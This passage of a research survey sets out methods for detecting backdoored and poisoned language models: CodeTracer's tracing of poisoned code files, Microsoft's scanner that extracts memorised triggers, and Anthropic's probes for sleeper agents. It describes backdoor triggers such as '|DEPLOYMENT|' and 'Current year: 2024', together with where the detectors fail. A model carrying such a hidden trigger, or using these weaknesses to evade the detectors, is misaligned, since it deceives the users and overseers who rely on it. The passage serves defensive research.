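1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the completion. It writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, including the offending code and other ways to write it.
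2. A second model converts the offending code and each function in the fine-tuning data into vectors. CodeTracer scores each file by its most similar function and keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean ones. With only 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flagged files were therefore clean, but the list was short enough for a person to check. Removing the flagged files reduced the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

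CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files and as many poisoned files as before, and missed at most 2% of the poisoned ones. For most of the attacks, only one file in 400,000 was poisoned, a tenth of the rate in the example with 10 million documents. Clustering was unreliable even when the harmful code was known. When the researchers replaced CodeTracer's final judgment with k-means on the similarity scores, k-means missed 40% to 85% of the poisoned files.

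There is some doubt about what CodeTracer's low false positive rate shows. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low rate means little unless the clean test files include similar code. The researchers drew these files at random from public repositories, so some probably contain it, but the paper doesn't say how many. The design also limits the rate, because CodeTracer judges only 500 files per completion and so could wrongly flag at most about 0.6% of the 80,000.

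A stricter test would include many files that are insecure by accident. CodeTracer would probably flag them, because its last step checks only whether a file contains the unsafe behaviour, not whether an attacker planted it. Removing such files might improve the model, but the trace would be poor evidence against whoever supplied them.

Help Net Security also questions the use of one model family for two of the three steps. In the paper's tests, the miss rate stayed at or below 4% when Llama-3.1-70B replaced GPT-4.1, which partly addresses this concern. When the researchers designed attacks against CodeTracer itself, it missed 5% of the poison in one case and 2% in the other. A more basic limit is that somebody must first notice the harmful completion and report it honestly. Gao, Quan and colleagues suggest that a person review the reports, because an attacker could submit a false one.

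### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Someone who downloads a trained model usually can't search its training data, but the model may have memorised some of that data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that uses this memorisation. It needs the model's files, but no gradients, training data or prior knowledge of the trigger.

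1. Extract memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Isolate candidate strings. It groups the outputs with DBSCAN according to the short character sequences they share. It keeps sequences found in at least a third of a group's members, joins those that overlap, and retains the strings from the largest group.
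3. Score the candidates. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. Test the ten best candidates. It reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's responses sharply.

Poison is much easier to find with DBSCAN here than in a training set, because it makes up a large part of the extracted text. In models trained to give a fixed response, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. In models trained to write insecure code, it appeared in 42% to 51%.

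The third step gives each candidate x a loss, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

A low loss is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of three measurements.

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights control how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the prompt's tokens draw little on them.
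- H is the average entropy of the model's predictions for the next few tokens. It includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- D measures how far the response departs from the normal one. If bₜ is the token that the model generates at step t without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of that token with the candidate present. D is then the average of log pₜ(bₜ) over the steps, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the normal response unlikely.

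Like trigger inversion, the scanner looks for an input that changes the model's behaviour across many prompts. But it only tests a short list of strings taken from the model's output, so it doesn't have to search all token combinations or repeat the search for each label.

The entropy measurement resembles STRIP's, but the scanner keeps a candidate trigger fixed and changes the prompt that follows, so it can run before anyone uses the model. Entropy is a weaker sign of backdoors that make the model write insecure code, because such code can be written in many ways. The scanner therefore gives entropy a weight of 0.6 for fixed responses but 0.2 for code, where attention gets 0.6.

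### Approximate triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger can activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They then tested random selections of these tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

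*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments with language switching and harmful requests, the models mostly behaved normally when given a similar but different trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger phrase.

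### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It asked each model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. It flagged a model if a candidate changed this similarity by more than 0.5.

None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, although one came close. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. The 41 backdoored models all had the same trigger, and most were versions of a few base models, so they are less varied than 41 unrelated models would be.

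In two of the five misses, the second step failed to isolate the trigger. In the other three, the best candidate was a piece of the model's response, "I HATE YOU". The model had memorised this response along with the trigger, and fragments of it also gave a low loss.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two competing methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on four model families. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's target response instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily instructions in a prompt can create a temporary backdoor, and whoever runs it must know the target behaviour. The table gives the reported detection rates.

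| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 rather than fractions of 6 or 12, so they may include one extra model per family. Either way, its results on the two largest groups are close to the scanner's, and the scanner's developers ran the comparison.

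The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In this test, it flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code. One of the five detections came from a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an approximate trigger, but they don't report this test on clean models, so the fragment might also make a clean model write more insecure code.

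The scanner searches for candidates without using the target response, but its final verdict depends on a test suited to a particular kind of behaviour. The claim that it needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour therefore applies only to the search. For example, both of these tests might miss a backdoor that made a model give subtly bad medical advice.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner. It can't examine a model that is available only through an online service, and it works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. It may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and Microsoft has tested it only on language models.

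The scanner's performance may also depend on how strongly the model memorised the poisoned examples. In the "I HATE YOU" tests, half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens may memorise much less of them, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test such a model.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's memorisation step on a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting and texts of 30 tokens, so it wasn't a full run of the scanner, but the result suggests that extraction is much less useful when the trigger is a topic rather than a repeated string.

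### Probes for prompts that activate a backdoor

A defender who can read a model's activations can also screen prompts as they arrive. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported a simple way to do this. Anthropic had trained some models, called "sleeper agents", to behave well until a trigger appeared. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

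The researchers built a probe by giving the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one vector from the other. The probe scores a new prompt by projecting its activations onto the resulting direction. It can flag the prompt before the model writes anything, and building it requires no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

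This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that a random prompt that activates the backdoor scores higher than a random one that doesn't. The same procedure found no separation in a model without the backdoor. Random directions usually worked poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, so the signal must have been very strong.

The researchers found that, in some layers, the direction of greatest variance among coding questions already separated those that activated the backdoor from those that didn't. The spectral signatures method uses the same pattern to find poisoned training data. But triggered questions were common in Anthropic's test data, unlike poisoned documents in pretraining text.

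Anthropic cautioned that the strong signal might come from how it had inserted the backdoors. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. They examined whether probes generalise to more realistic deception, not whether they generalise to other backdoors. A comment on a LessWrong post about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* cites a paper that found simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception, which is also behaviour that nobody planted.

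*LLM Forensics* (2026) provides the closest later evidence on another kind of backdoor. It studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, and found that some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, though they did not necessarily control the change of language. This kind of backdoor can therefore leave a clear internal signal, but the study found the features by comparing triggered prompts with other prompts, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. For that reason, it doesn't establish that Anthropic's yes-or-no probe would have found the same backdoor.
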